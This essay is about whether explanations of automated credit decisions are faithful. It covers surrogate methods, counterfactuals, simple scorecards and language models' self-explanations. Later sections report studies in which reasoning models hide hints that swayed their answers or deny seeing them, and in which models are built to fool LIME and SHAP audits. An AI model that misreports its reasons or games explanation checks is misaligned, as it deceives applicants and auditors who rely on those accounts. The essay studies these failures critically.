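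Regulation B no longer provides for the effects test, so an applicant can do less with a faithful reason. If a letter cites her scan, for example, and older people upload scans more often, the test might once have helped her challenge the practice. Under the regulation, she would now need to show that the lender treated her differently because of her age, although the lender would still have to tell her about the scan.

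### Inaccurate notices in Massachusetts

States can also act against inaccurate notices. In July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025), the state alleged that the company's AI models disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. The company used a three-stage process that included "knockout rules". The state relied on its own consumer protection law, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices.

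The National Law Review reports allegations that the company's refusal notices failed to give the real reasons because of limitations in the design of its system, and that its staff could override the models without any written policy. Either practice can make a notice inaccurate. The software that writes the notices cannot include a reason it does not receive, and after an override, the reasons behind the score are no longer the real reasons for the decision.

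The settlement requires the company to introduce controls on its use of AI, test its lending for fairness every year, stop using certain variables and report to the state. It resolved the allegations without proving them. The settlement covered discrimination and oversight as well as notices, so the $2.5 million does not show how much inaccurate reasons alone would cost a lender.

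## Simplifying a complex model without misdescribing it

A refusal letter that names two features can be true even though it leaves out almost everything a complex model computed. For example, "Without the late payment, you would have scored 205" can be true however many other calculations went into the score. But many explanations of complex models replace the original with a simpler model and describe how the simpler one works. Philosophers of science have long asked when a partly false description can still explain something, mostly using examples from physics.

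### Distortions that do no harm

An *idealization* is a deliberate distortion in a scientific model. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026) mentions Newtonian physics, which can treat the Earth as a single point when calculating its path around the Sun. The ideal gas law is another example:

PV = nRT

The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, T its temperature, n the amount of gas and R a constant. The law assumes that gas particles do not interact. Real gas particles do interact, but the law still helps to explain why a balloon swells as it rises.

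Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares this with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption was removed because it put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms. The gas law also contains falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't be what was wrong with the nitrogen model.

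Sullivan, drawing on the philosopher Strevens, answers that a good idealization of this kind distorts only what makes no difference to the result. At low pressure and high temperature, interactions between particles hardly affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Physicists can check this by adding more and more accurate terms for the interactions, each of which contributes almost nothing. At high pressure the interactions matter, so the ideal gas law fails and physicists use a different equation. By contrast, the distance nitrogen travels from a road always mattered, because people used the model to decide who was to blame.

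According to Sullivan, the philosopher Fleisher argues that methods that rank features by importance are idealizations of the same type as the gas law. They simplify the model, identify the features that made a difference, and pick out one causal pattern from many. If he is right, an explanation method can work quite differently from a neural network and still help people understand the network. Sullivan agrees that the methods are meant to do this, but finds that the leading ones often fail.

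In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) takes the stricter view that a scientific explanation must be true, both in what it explains and in the reasons it gives. He also holds that current AI explanations differ too much from scientific ones to count as the same kind of thing. The gas law is a difficult case for this rule, but as Sullivan points out, the law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it distorts. A loan applicant has no such knowledge of the lender's model. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) similarly warns that calling a simple approximation an "explanation" suggests reliable knowledge of how the complex model works, even though the approximation may hold only for a limited range of cases.

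A simplification therefore has to preserve whatever its reader will rely on, which varies from reader to reader. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a faithful description of a reliable model can give a weak form of understanding without a full explanation, by showing which features or concepts the model uses and how they are connected. This might be enough for a researcher looking for patterns in loan defaults. But an applicant who was refused a loan needs to know what would have got her the loan, and a description that is right about most applicants may be wrong about what would have changed her result.

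One of Sullivan's proposed tests fits her situation well. It resembles the sufficiency test, but it tries every combination of the features that the explanation leaves out, removing them and checking whether the decision stays the same:

b(X − Y) = b(X), for every set Y of features that the explanation leaves out

Here b is the original model and X is the full set of features. If removing a feature means giving the applicant the best possible points for it, a letter that cites both her late payment and her card use also passes this test, but one that cites only the late payment fails.

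A lender that runs this test doesn't have to put back every calculation it left out. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* similarly argues that scientists can justify an idealization without fully reversing it. But in 2024, Sullivan knew of no experimental method that applied the test to explanations of machine learning models.

### How a surrogate model works

The best-known way to simplify a complex model is to fit a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates it. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues developed, does this separately for each decision:

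1. It describes the file in terms that a person can understand, such as whether it contains a late payment.
2. It creates altered versions of the file and records the original model's output for each.
3. It gives more weight to the versions that are most like the original file.
4. It fits a simple model to these outputs, usually a weighted sum of the features.
5. It reports the weights in the sum as the explanation.

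Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, set out the mathematics for lawyers. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

In this formula, f is the original model, z is an altered file, and z′ is the same file in readable terms. The weight π(z) is larger for files closer to the original file, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Babic and Cohen stress that there is no purely mathematical way to decide how to measure closeness, error or complexity, so LIME's users have to choose the measures.

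Suppose the lender's model scores people as the points table does, but deducts another 30 points from anyone who has both a late payment and heavy card use. The applicant's score falls from 170 to 140. The lender applies LIME to these two features and leaves the rest of her file unchanged. LIME normally samples many altered files, but these two features have only four possible combinations.

| File | Weight | Model's score | Surrogate's score |
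|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's own | 1 | 140 | 143.3 |
| No late payment | 0.5 | 205 | 198.3 |
| Card use under 30% | 0.5 | 205 | 198.3 |
| Neither fault | 0.25 | 240 | 253.3 |

The best-fitting sum starts at 253.3 points and subtracts 55 for the late payment and 55 for heavy card use. It reproduces her refusal and is never off by more than about 13 points. But it implies that she would still have been just short of 200 without the late payment, whereas the model would have given her 205 and approved her. If she trusted the surrogate, she might not bother to dispute a late payment that was someone else's.

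The surrogate fails here because a plain sum cannot express a penalty for two faults together. The chosen weights also affect the answer. If all four files counted equally, the surrogate would assign each fault a penalty of 50 points instead of 55.

### Must explanations be wrong?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this problem is unavoidable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she writes that explanations for models too complex to follow "must be wrong." She argues that if a simple explanation matched the original model perfectly, the lender could make its decisions with the explanation and discard the model. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore disagree with it somewhere. If the two agree 90 percent of the time, the explanation is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and nobody can tell from the explanation alone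 which ones.

Real surrogates can be less accurate than that. Sullivan cites tests in which the best method approached only 85 percent agreement with the original model, and LIME often scored lower. An average may also hide where the errors fall. In the example above, the surrogate gets the decision right for the applicant's own file and for a file with neither fault, but wrong for both files near the cutoff, which are the ones she would ask about.

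An explanation can correctly predict a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Zerilli defended citing race to explain the scores of a tool that uses only age and criminal history, as long as the explanation predicts the scores. Rudin discussed the same kind of tool and called such an explanation unfaithful, because the tool never used race. She said it would confuse a judge, a lawyer or the defendant, and suggested calling the output of such methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

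Her argument is convincing about surrogates that claim to describe a model in general, but it doesn't apply to every short statement about the model. For example, "Without the late payment, you would have scored 205" describes one change to one file. The lender can check it by running the file with that change through the original model, and its being true doesn't show whether a simpler model could replace the original. Her argument depends on the explanation being a second model that makes its own predictions, but a letter can explain a decision without being such a model.

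### The legal objection

Babic and Cohen use this problem to argue against laws that require such explanations. They imagine a law school that uses a small neural network to admit applicants based on their college grade average and their score on the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. On a chart, the network's boundary between admission and rejection is a curve. LIME replaces it with a straight line that fits well at LSAT scores of about 165 but poorly at 175. There, an applicant who relied on the line would think she needed a grade average of about 3.0, when the network requires at least 3.4.

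LIME's defenders can reply that she should have received a line fitted to her own file. Babic and Cohen think this makes matters worse. They draw a line for each of two rejected students and show that each line would have admitted the other student. If the students compare their explanations, they will find that the school has not applied either rule consistently. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design" and extend the criticism to SHAP, software that calculates Shapley values.

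Babic and Cohen compare the method to a court clerk who has to tell a prisoner why a judge refused him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives the lack of one as the reason. This explanation fits the data, but so would many others. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, a person would dismiss this as a coincidence, but an algorithm looking for patterns could not tell the two patterns apart. Babic and Cohen would prefer the clerk to say that nobody knows why the judge decided as she did, that the decision is defensible on several grounds, and that a diploma might have helped.

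The comparison slightly understates what LIME can do. The clerk can only observe the judge's past decisions, whereas LIME changes the file and measures how the model's output changes. If T-shirt colour had no effect on the model, varying it would usually show that. Giving two people different explanations isn't necessarily insincere either. A curve's slope differs from place to place, so a straight line that describes the network accurately near one applicant can describe it badly near another. The school would mislead its applicants if it presented either applicant's line as its rule, or let them use it for changes too large for the line to fit. To avoid this, it could say how far each line holds and check each applicant's likely next steps on the network itself.

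Babic and Cohen also consider an objection from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that people are owed a legitimate reason, which need not be the actual one. A bank could cite a low credit score or a low income, if these were true and acceptable grounds for refusal, without knowing what decided the case. Babic and Cohen answer that people who ask for a reason want the one that moved the decision-maker. They imagine someone who turns a man down because he is under six feet tall and is soon seriously dating someone who is 5′8″. Insisting that height is an acceptable reason for rejecting people would not help much. The same difference separates a justification from a rationalization, and the law school could honestly give its applicants a justification if it labelled it as one.

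### Explanations built to hide a feature

Someone can also make a surrogate fail on purpose. Sullivan describes work from 2020 in which Slack and colleagues produced LIME and SHAP explanations that hid the feature that mattered most to the model. This is possible because many of the altered files these methods rely on resemble no real person, so a model can treat them differently from genuine applications. A lender's model could refuse real applicants because of a prohibited characteristic, such as race, while responding to the artificial files as if only card use mattered. LIME would then report card use as the reason for the refusals.

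Such a surrogate might agree with the model on almost every real file, particularly if card use correlates with race. Sullivan concludes that agreement on outputs may have to be combined with the removal test, which checks the features that the explanation dismisses. An auditor can apply the same idea by changing only the suspect characteristic in real files and rerunning the model. This would not catch a model that reached the same result through proxies, and the auditor would need to make sure that the model tested is the one the lender uses.

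In 2021, Slack and colleagues found a similar weakness in methods that search for counterfactual explanations step by step. These methods can settle on different answers, which leaves room for manipulation. A company can also mislead people without tampering with its model, by trying several explanation methods and publishing the most favorable result. Sullivan calls this explanation hacking, or fairwashing when it makes an unfair model look fair. These demonstrations don't establish how many lenders mislead people this way, but the fact that a dishonest lender could is a good reason not to accept a post-hoc explanation as proof that a model ignores a prohibited feature.

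### Counterfactuals and what they leave out

A counterfactual explanation uses the original model instead of a surrogate. Software looks for a small change to the file that reverses the model's decision. Sullivan notes that, because the results come from the original model, supporters of the method say its statements cannot be false. Under the original points table, the lender could tell the applicant that she would have got the loan either with card use under 30 percent or with no late payment, and that a longer credit history alone would not have been enough.

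All three statements are true, but none shows which factor weighed most. A counterfactual shows only whether a change would put the applicant over the cutoff, so the answers change if the lender moves the cutoff, even when the points stay the same.

| Change to her file | New score | Cutoff at 190 | Cutoff at 200 | Cutoff at 210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No late payment | 205 | Approved | Approved | Refused |
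| Card use under 30% | 205 | Approved | Approved | Refused |
| Longer credit history | 195 | Approved | Refused | Refused |

With a cutoff of 190, her short history would look just as important as her late payment, though it took 10 fewer points off her score. With a cutoff of 210, no single change would get her the loan, so a program that tried only one change at a time would report nothing, even though any two of the three changes would be enough. In all these cases she lost the same 35, 35 and 25 points.

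Someone also has to choose which counterfactuals the applicant sees. Programs often look for the smallest change, but there is no natural way to compare removing one late payment with cutting card use by 50 percentage points. Sullivan regards this selection as another form of idealization because it presents some possibilities as relevant and leaves out the rest. The right choice depends on the purpose. Sullivan lists three that the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed: explaining a decision, giving grounds to contest it, and showing people how to change it. The counterfactual about card use helps the applicant reapply, while the one about the late payment helps her contest a wrong record. A lender that sends only the "most actionable" change could therefore hide its own mistake.

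### Taking a fact about the model for a fact about the world

Even a well-chosen counterfactual can be misread. "If you had used less of your credit, we would have approved you" describes how the lender's model responds to a file, but the applicant may take it to mean that using less credit would make her more likely to repay. The model relies only on a correlation between low credit use and repayment. If she paid down her card with a loan from her brother that did not appear in her file, her score would rise even though she owed just as much as before.

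Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, tested whether such explanations lead people to mistake the features a system uses for causes in the real world. They point out that people regularly use counterfactuals to express causes, while most AI systems capture only associations in data. In the first of two experiments, which had 364 participants in total, people who saw counterfactual explanations became more inclined to regard the features as real-world causes. In the second, a warning that such systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes weakened the effect.

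A lender could add a similar warning: "This tells you how we calculate your score. It does not mean that a change would make you better able to repay." The lender would need to word this carefully, because changing the entry for card use causes the score to change. A reader who thought the two were only correlated would miss a useful way to improve their score.

People may also overestimate how much counterfactuals help them understand a decision. In four experiments with 731 participants, *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* compared counterfactuals with "because" statements. The AI system made decisions about a familiar subject, alcohol and driving, or an unfamiliar one, chemical safety. Participants judged the counterfactuals more helpful, but the counterfactuals improved their predictions of the system's decisions no more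 than the "because" statements did.

### Does a simple model have to be less accurate?

Rudin's solution is to use models that people can follow instead of explaining complex ones. She calls it a myth that such models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim is mainly about *structured data*, meaning tables of meaningful entries such as payment records, which includes credit files. She says simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such data once it is properly prepared.

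One of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using repair notes, inspection data and cable accounts that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Because the researchers could see how their models worked, they found and corrected mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. The most accurate models they found were simple.

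Her other main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. She reports that three rules based on age and the number of past crimes are just as accurate, although COMPAS needs more than 130 entries for each person. More entries create more chances for error. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries and mistakes are independent, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 11 percent of forms with twelve entries.

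Babic and Cohen agree with Rudin that people should prefer models they can understand where these work well, but they think such models are sometimes less accurate, for example in medicine. In their law school example, a straight-line model made nine mistakes about 150 students and a neural network made six. They invented the data to illustrate the problem, so these numbers are not evidence of how often it arises. Rudin's examples are real, but she picked them from her own field, and they date from 2018 or earlier. They show that a simple model can match a complex one, but not that it will do so for a particular lender, whose alternatives to a simple model may now be better than the ones she had in mind.

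A fair comparison also has to allow for chance. Lin and Wang's 100 boosted-tree models differed only in their random seed, yet their scores for ranking defaulters above non-defaulters varied by 0.7 percentage points. If a lender trained one complex model and it scored half a percentage point higher than the lender's points table on this measure, a different seed might have removed most or all of the difference. The lender would need to train the complex model several times and test both kinds of model on later loans that weren't used to train either.

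If the simple model is still less accurate than the complex one, the difference may matter. For a lender with 100,000 applicants, one percentage point more wrong decisions means 1,000 more people wrongly refused or given loans they can't repay. But some applicants would find and correct mistakes in their files if they could follow the model. An accuracy test on past records treats those mistakes as true, so it doesn't measure this benefit of the simple model.

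### Germany's published credit score

In March 2026, the credit agency SCHUFA replaced its complicated consumer score with a simpler one. SCHUFA collects data from more than 10,000 companies, and people in Germany need its reports to rent a home, open a bank account or borrow. The old score used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* The new one uses twelve. Each criterion earns points, and a higher total suggests better creditworthiness (Biallo, 2026). Consumers can see the criteria and calculate the score themselves, according to *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026).

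BIIA, a trade body for the business information industry, reports that before the change, the "basic score" SCHUFA gave consumers was not the score it showed to businesses. No explanation of the basic score, however clear, could therefore faithfully explain a company's refusal. SCHUFA says that people and companies now see the same score for the first time, and calls it the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks.

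For now, this is only partly true in practice. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?* says that about 25 percent of the companies that used its older industry scores have switched, and expects about 50 percent to have done so by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before switching. Someone refused by a company that has not switched could calculate her new score correctly without learning anything about the score that counted against her. A company that does use the new score may have its own cutoff and other tests, which SCHUFA's points do not explain.

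Publishing the rules did not satisfy everyone either. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organizations, reports complaints from people whose ratings fell from very good or excellent to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", although their finances had not changed. One of them wrote in March 2026 that the drop was neither transparent nor justified. The complaints don't show how many people were affected, but they do show a limit of publishing a table. People can see from it how they earned their present points, but not why they did better under the old method, which had many more criteria and which they could not calculate. The true explanation may be that SCHUFA changed its method.

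Some of the new rules are easier to defend once people can see them. PwC Legal explains that several credit enquiries within 28 days now count as one, so that people no longer lose out by comparing offers. Careful borrowers can act on a rule like this, and critics can dispute it.

Rudin feared that companies would not publish simple models because they could then no longer charge for predictions. SCHUFA's case suggests that this depends on what the company sells. Anyone can now apply its table to their own record, but a rival would still need the records of millions of other people. The reduction from 250 criteria to twelve does not by itself prove anything about accuracy. Testing Rudin's claim about accuracy would require applying both methods to the same people and comparing how well each predicted who later failed to pay.

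### Testing a simple account of a network

A lender that keeps its neural network can still check whether a simple account of it is true. *Causal abstraction* is a formal way to do this. The tester writes the simple account as a small model with named parts, and matches each part with a group of quantities inside the network. She then changes a part of the account, changes the matching part of the network, and checks whether the account predicts what the network does:

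A(x, with part P taken from s) = N(x, with the matching part taken from s)

Here A is the decision according to the simple account, N is the network's decision, and x and s are two files. The equation has to hold for every pair of files tested.

The network described earlier may combine an applicant's scan, the age of her oldest account and her email provider into an estimate of her age. On the simple explanation, it makes this estimate and refuses people if the estimate is high. To test this, the tester runs a file that should give a low estimate, copies the quantities that supposedly hold the estimate, and puts them into the network while it processes a file that should give a high one. If the explanation is true, the network should now approve the second file, even though that file still contains the scan and the old account. The reverse swap should produce a refusal, and a swap between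 two files with different entries but the same estimate should change nothing. If the network still refuses the second file after the first swap, either the tester has misidentified the quantities that hold the estimate or the explanation is false.

An account that passes the test may leave out millions of weights and still correctly describe how the network reached its decision, at least at the level of detail it claims. The test can also distinguish between two systems that always make the same decisions. The program that looks up stored decisions would agree with the points table on every file, but nothing in it represents the points for payment history, so "it adds up points" would be a false account of how it works.

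Passing the test is weaker evidence if the tester can match the account to any combination of the network's quantities, because she can probably find one that fits even a false account. She should therefore limit the search in advance and repeat the test on files not used in the search. Swapping can also put the network into a state that no real file would produce, which is the same problem as testing a model on impossible files. If the account predicts only 90 percent of the swaps correctly, Rudin's objection still applies, because the applicant's case may be among the other 10 percent.

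The applicant can't run the test herself, because it requires access to the network's inner workings. A vague account, such as "The network assesses your risk and refuses you if it is too high", might also pass every swap but give her no useful information. Even if every swap in the example succeeds, that shows only that the network combines the three entries into one quantity and acts on it. To find out whether the quantity estimates age, someone has to compare it with applicants' actual ages.

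## When a language model states its own reasons

A lender that uses a language model can ask it for its reasons, which seems easier than examining the network's inner workings. Suppose the lender gives the applicant's file to a language model as prose. The model recommends refusal and adds, "The applicant paid late in the past year and uses more than 80 percent of her available credit, which suggests financial strain." This is a *self-explanation*, a language model's own statement of why it gave an answer. Both facts are in her file, but the lender still doesn't know whether they or her scanned bank statement led to the recommendation.

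The model generates its reasons in the same way as its recommendation, by repeatedly calculating what text is likely to come next. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes, and even its developers don't understand how it does most of what it does. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting text that people wrote, and later for giving correct or helpful answers. It never compares the model's explanations with its computations. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that this training also doesn't reward a model for accurately predicting its own behaviour in a separate conversation.

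The training text probably includes many human explanations of refused loans, so the model can write a convincing one whether or not it fits this refusal. The explanation may still be true, because the same network processed the same file to produce both the recommendation and the reasons. It may have relied on the same facts each time, but the explanation's fluency is not evidence that it did.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

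Many models can write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model then generates its answer from both the question and the reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the answer. If the lender asks for reasons only after the model has answered, the explanation cannot have affected the decision, although it may still describe the decision correctly.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes two ways to test whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning before it. Researchers can cut the reasoning off partway or insert mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. For example, the lender could change "one late payment" to "no late payments" in the model's reasoning and see whether it still recommends refusal.

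Written reasoning can affect a model's answer and still leave out the real cause. The scan might lead the model to write mainly about the applicant's faults, and that one-sided reasoning might then lead to a refusal without telling a reader anything about the scan.

An Anthropic experiment shows how much a model's explanation of its answer can differ from the computation that produced it. Researchers traced what happened inside a model, which Willison identifies as Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added numbers. They found paths working in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another calculating its last digit exactly. To add 47 and 38, for example, one path might give a number in the eighties and the other a final 5, making 85. But when the researchers asked the model afterwards how it had reached its answer, it described the method taught in school of adding the last digits and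 carrying the one.

Checking the model's sums could not have revealed the mismatch between its explanation and its computation, because the school method it described also gives the right answer. In a loan decision, such a mismatch could do harm, because the model could describe a textbook credit assessment while relying on a method that gives different results for some applicants. The example covers one model and one simple task, so it does not show how often such mismatches occur.

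### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that the reasoning a language model writes before its answer can omit what influenced that answer. They gave models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). On new questions, the models were more likely to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and their reasoning supported that choice without mentioning the pattern.

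Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the influence of position with a question about whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. The model chose option (B), "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are common in football. After the two options swapped places, it chose (B) again, which now meant "implausible", and gave another reasonable-sounding explanation, that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throw-ins.

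Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tests two reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the models disclosed the hints they used. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, the hints took six forms, including a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer.

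The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it used only 25 percent of the time and R1 only 39 percent. The rates fell to 20 and 29 percent for potentially harmful prompts, and models also disclosed less on harder questions. The researchers' forum post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* limits one of their conclusions to settings like theirs, where a model can do the task without written reasoning.

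*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test and found that R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of the hints that influenced it, which is higher than the earlier figure but still leaves about a quarter unacknowledged. The paper suggests that its figure is higher because its hints were more explicit, its definition of acknowledgment was broader, and the model may have changed in the meantime. No single disclosure rate therefore describes R1 in general.

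*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models are significantly more likely than other models to mention a cue that influenced their answer. But they can also deny seeing one. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which a hint in the question changed a model's answer, but the model wrote that it saw no hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint the model used. The model might really have ruled out all but two answers by the steps it wrote down, then used the hint to choose between them. But if the scan decided the case, a refusal letter that leaves it out has failed, even if every reason it gives played some part in the decision.

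The hint test may also be losing its usefulness. Anthropic has reported that its newer models no longer use the hints, which would leave little to measure. A forum post, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, disputes this, though by its own account it is about as rigorous as an interim research update.

### The insertion test

The hint test looks only at cases where the hint changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every hint would get a perfect score. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a test that avoids this problem:

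1. Give the model a question and record its decision.
2. Insert one detail, ask again, and see whether the decision changes.
3. See whether the model's explanation of its new decision mentions the detail.
4. Repeat this for many questions and calculate the correlation between changed decisions and mentions.

In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model says he did it to be helpful. When the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model says instead that he wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if adding it changed the model's decision, as it did here, and leave it out otherwise.

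Suppose the lender takes 200 files with digital bank statements and replaces each statement with a scan. For each of two hypothetical models, the decision changes in 100 of the files.

| | Decision changed, scan mentioned (a) | Decision changed, scan omitted (b) | Decision unchanged, scan mentioned (c) | Decision unchanged, scan omitted (d) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 10 | 90 | 0.35 |
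| Model B | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

The correlation is

(a × d − b × c) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

For model A, this is (3,600 − 600) / √75,000,000, or about 0.35. Model B would score better on a hint test, because it mentions the scan in 80 percent of the cases where the scan mattered, compared with 40 percent for model A. But model B mentions the scan just as often when the scan made no difference, so a reader cannot tell from its explanations whether the scan mattered.

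Cheah and colleagues balance their data so that half of the insertions change the decision. In real lending the share might be much smaller. Suppose a scan changes only 50 of 1,000 decisions, and model A mentions it at the same rates as before. Its letters would cite the scan correctly 20 times and wrongly 95 times, so only 17 percent of the letters that cite it would be right. A lender therefore needs to know how often a factor changes decisions before relying on a model's mention of it.

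The test is also limited to details that someone thought to insert. Cheah and colleagues detect mentions by looking for forms of the inserted word, so they can miss a paraphrase. An explanation could also mention the scan only to say that it made no difference.

### Training a model to disclose its reasons

Since the test produces a result for each case, it can also supply the reward in *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. Cheah and colleagues rewarded two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, for mentioning an inserted detail that had changed the decision and for leaving out a detail that had not. For randomly inserted words, the models' correlations rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen.

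The researchers also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. For random words, these answers correlated with the truth at 0.54 and 0.55. But when the same models explained their decisions, they often wrote that the word had no effect, so learning to detect an influence did not reliably lead them to disclose it.

These gains may not carry over to lending. Cheah and colleagues trained Llama on random words and then tested it on inserted opinions, such as a teacher's view of the right answer. Its correlation was only 0.18. Qwen showed no transfer, and training on opinions did not help either model with random words. A lender that trained a model to disclose scans could not assume the model would also disclose the influence of an email provider.

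The measured gains may also be too high. The researchers used the untrained models' decisions to label which details mattered, and did not update these labels as training changed the models. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from decisions drifting towards the old labels. For inserted opinions, they report the same correlations, 0.664 and 0.607, for both training methods, which may be a mistake. The results for random words are therefore safer evidence.

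### Asking what would have changed the decision

The lender could instead ask the model what change would have led it to approve the applicant. Mayne and colleagues tested seven models on such questions, using simplified data about incomes, house prices and heart disease. They had each model judge every possible case, so they knew where its decisions changed. They then asked the model to alter a case so that the model's decision would change, and checked the altered case in a new conversation.

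The models usually suggested changes that worked but were much larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to make a house worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house in 46 percent of cases. Similarly, a lender's refusal letter could truthfully say that the applicant would have got the loan with a perfect payment record, no card debt and a thirty-year credit history, but she still wouldn't know which change she needed.

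When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter the decision, the models often suggested one that was too small. On the income data, the average share of suggestions that changed the decision fell from 97 to 36 percent. Across all the data, the models found the smallest effective change only 15 percent of the time. For example, a lender might tell the applicant to cut her card use from 80 to 75 percent, and she would still be refused when she reapplied.

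Unstable decisions do not explain most of these failures. The researchers reworded the income question 50 times for one model, and 91 percent of its failed suggestions failed under every wording. Arithmetic was not always the obstacle either, since o3 made no mistakes when asked which of several cases was closest to the original. In 30 samples of another model's reasoning, the researchers found that the model never tried to predict its own decision and wrote as if some other system would judge the case. Telling it to predict its own decisions raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 percent.

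*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) reported more encouraging results for larger models. It asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own decisions would change. With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that changed the decision rose by 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship between general ability and success.

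The tasks may account for much of the difference. A model can turn a negative film review into a positive one by replacing "terrible" with "great", which would change almost any model's decision. But finding the lowest income or card balance that changes a decision requires knowing about one particular model. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edits stayed to the original text, but they did not know the smallest edit that would have worked.

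They also found that a better-looking explanation can be less faithful. In one condition, the model first identified the key evidence for its decision and then edited that evidence. Its edits were smaller and more closely matched the evidence that people had marked, but they changed its decision less often. The lender doesn't have to rely on these suggestions, because it can test each one by running it through the model before including it in a letter.

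### Helping others predict the model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that self-explanations do contain useful information. They gave 18 models cases about health, business and ethics, and asked for a decision and an explanation. Other language models then predicted what each model would decide in a similar real case that differed in at most two features. They made one prediction without the explanation and another with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

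gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80 percent of the time without explanations and 86 percent with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 percent. The 18 models achieved gains of 11 to 37 percent.

This is better evidence for the applicant than an overall ability to predict refusals, because it concerns what happens when a few entries in a file change. But the predictors were language models, so the experiment does not show that people would benefit as much. It also measured averages, and between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

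The researchers also checked whether the explanations drew on self-knowledge by replacing each one with an explanation that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The original explanations always did better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with another model's. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that a different model could also supply, such as which facts usually matter in such cases. The small advantage of the original explanations is evidence that a model's explanations can reflect something about its own decisions.

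In early experiments, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped more when models reported higher confidence, so a lender might use reported confidence to pick out the good ones. But a model's reports about itself can change for irrelevant reasons. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models an impossible task and asked them to rate their distress from 1 to 7 at each step. The models could use a tool that was described as resetting their internal state but had no effect on the task. After they used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points.

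A neutral tool had a smaller effect, and an instruction to ignore the description did not prevent the drop in two of the four models. Szeider allows that the ratings might accurately reflect an internal state that the wording had changed. The experiment tested reported states, not reasons for decisions, but it suggests that a lender should not treat a model's statement "I am confident in this refusal" as an independent check.

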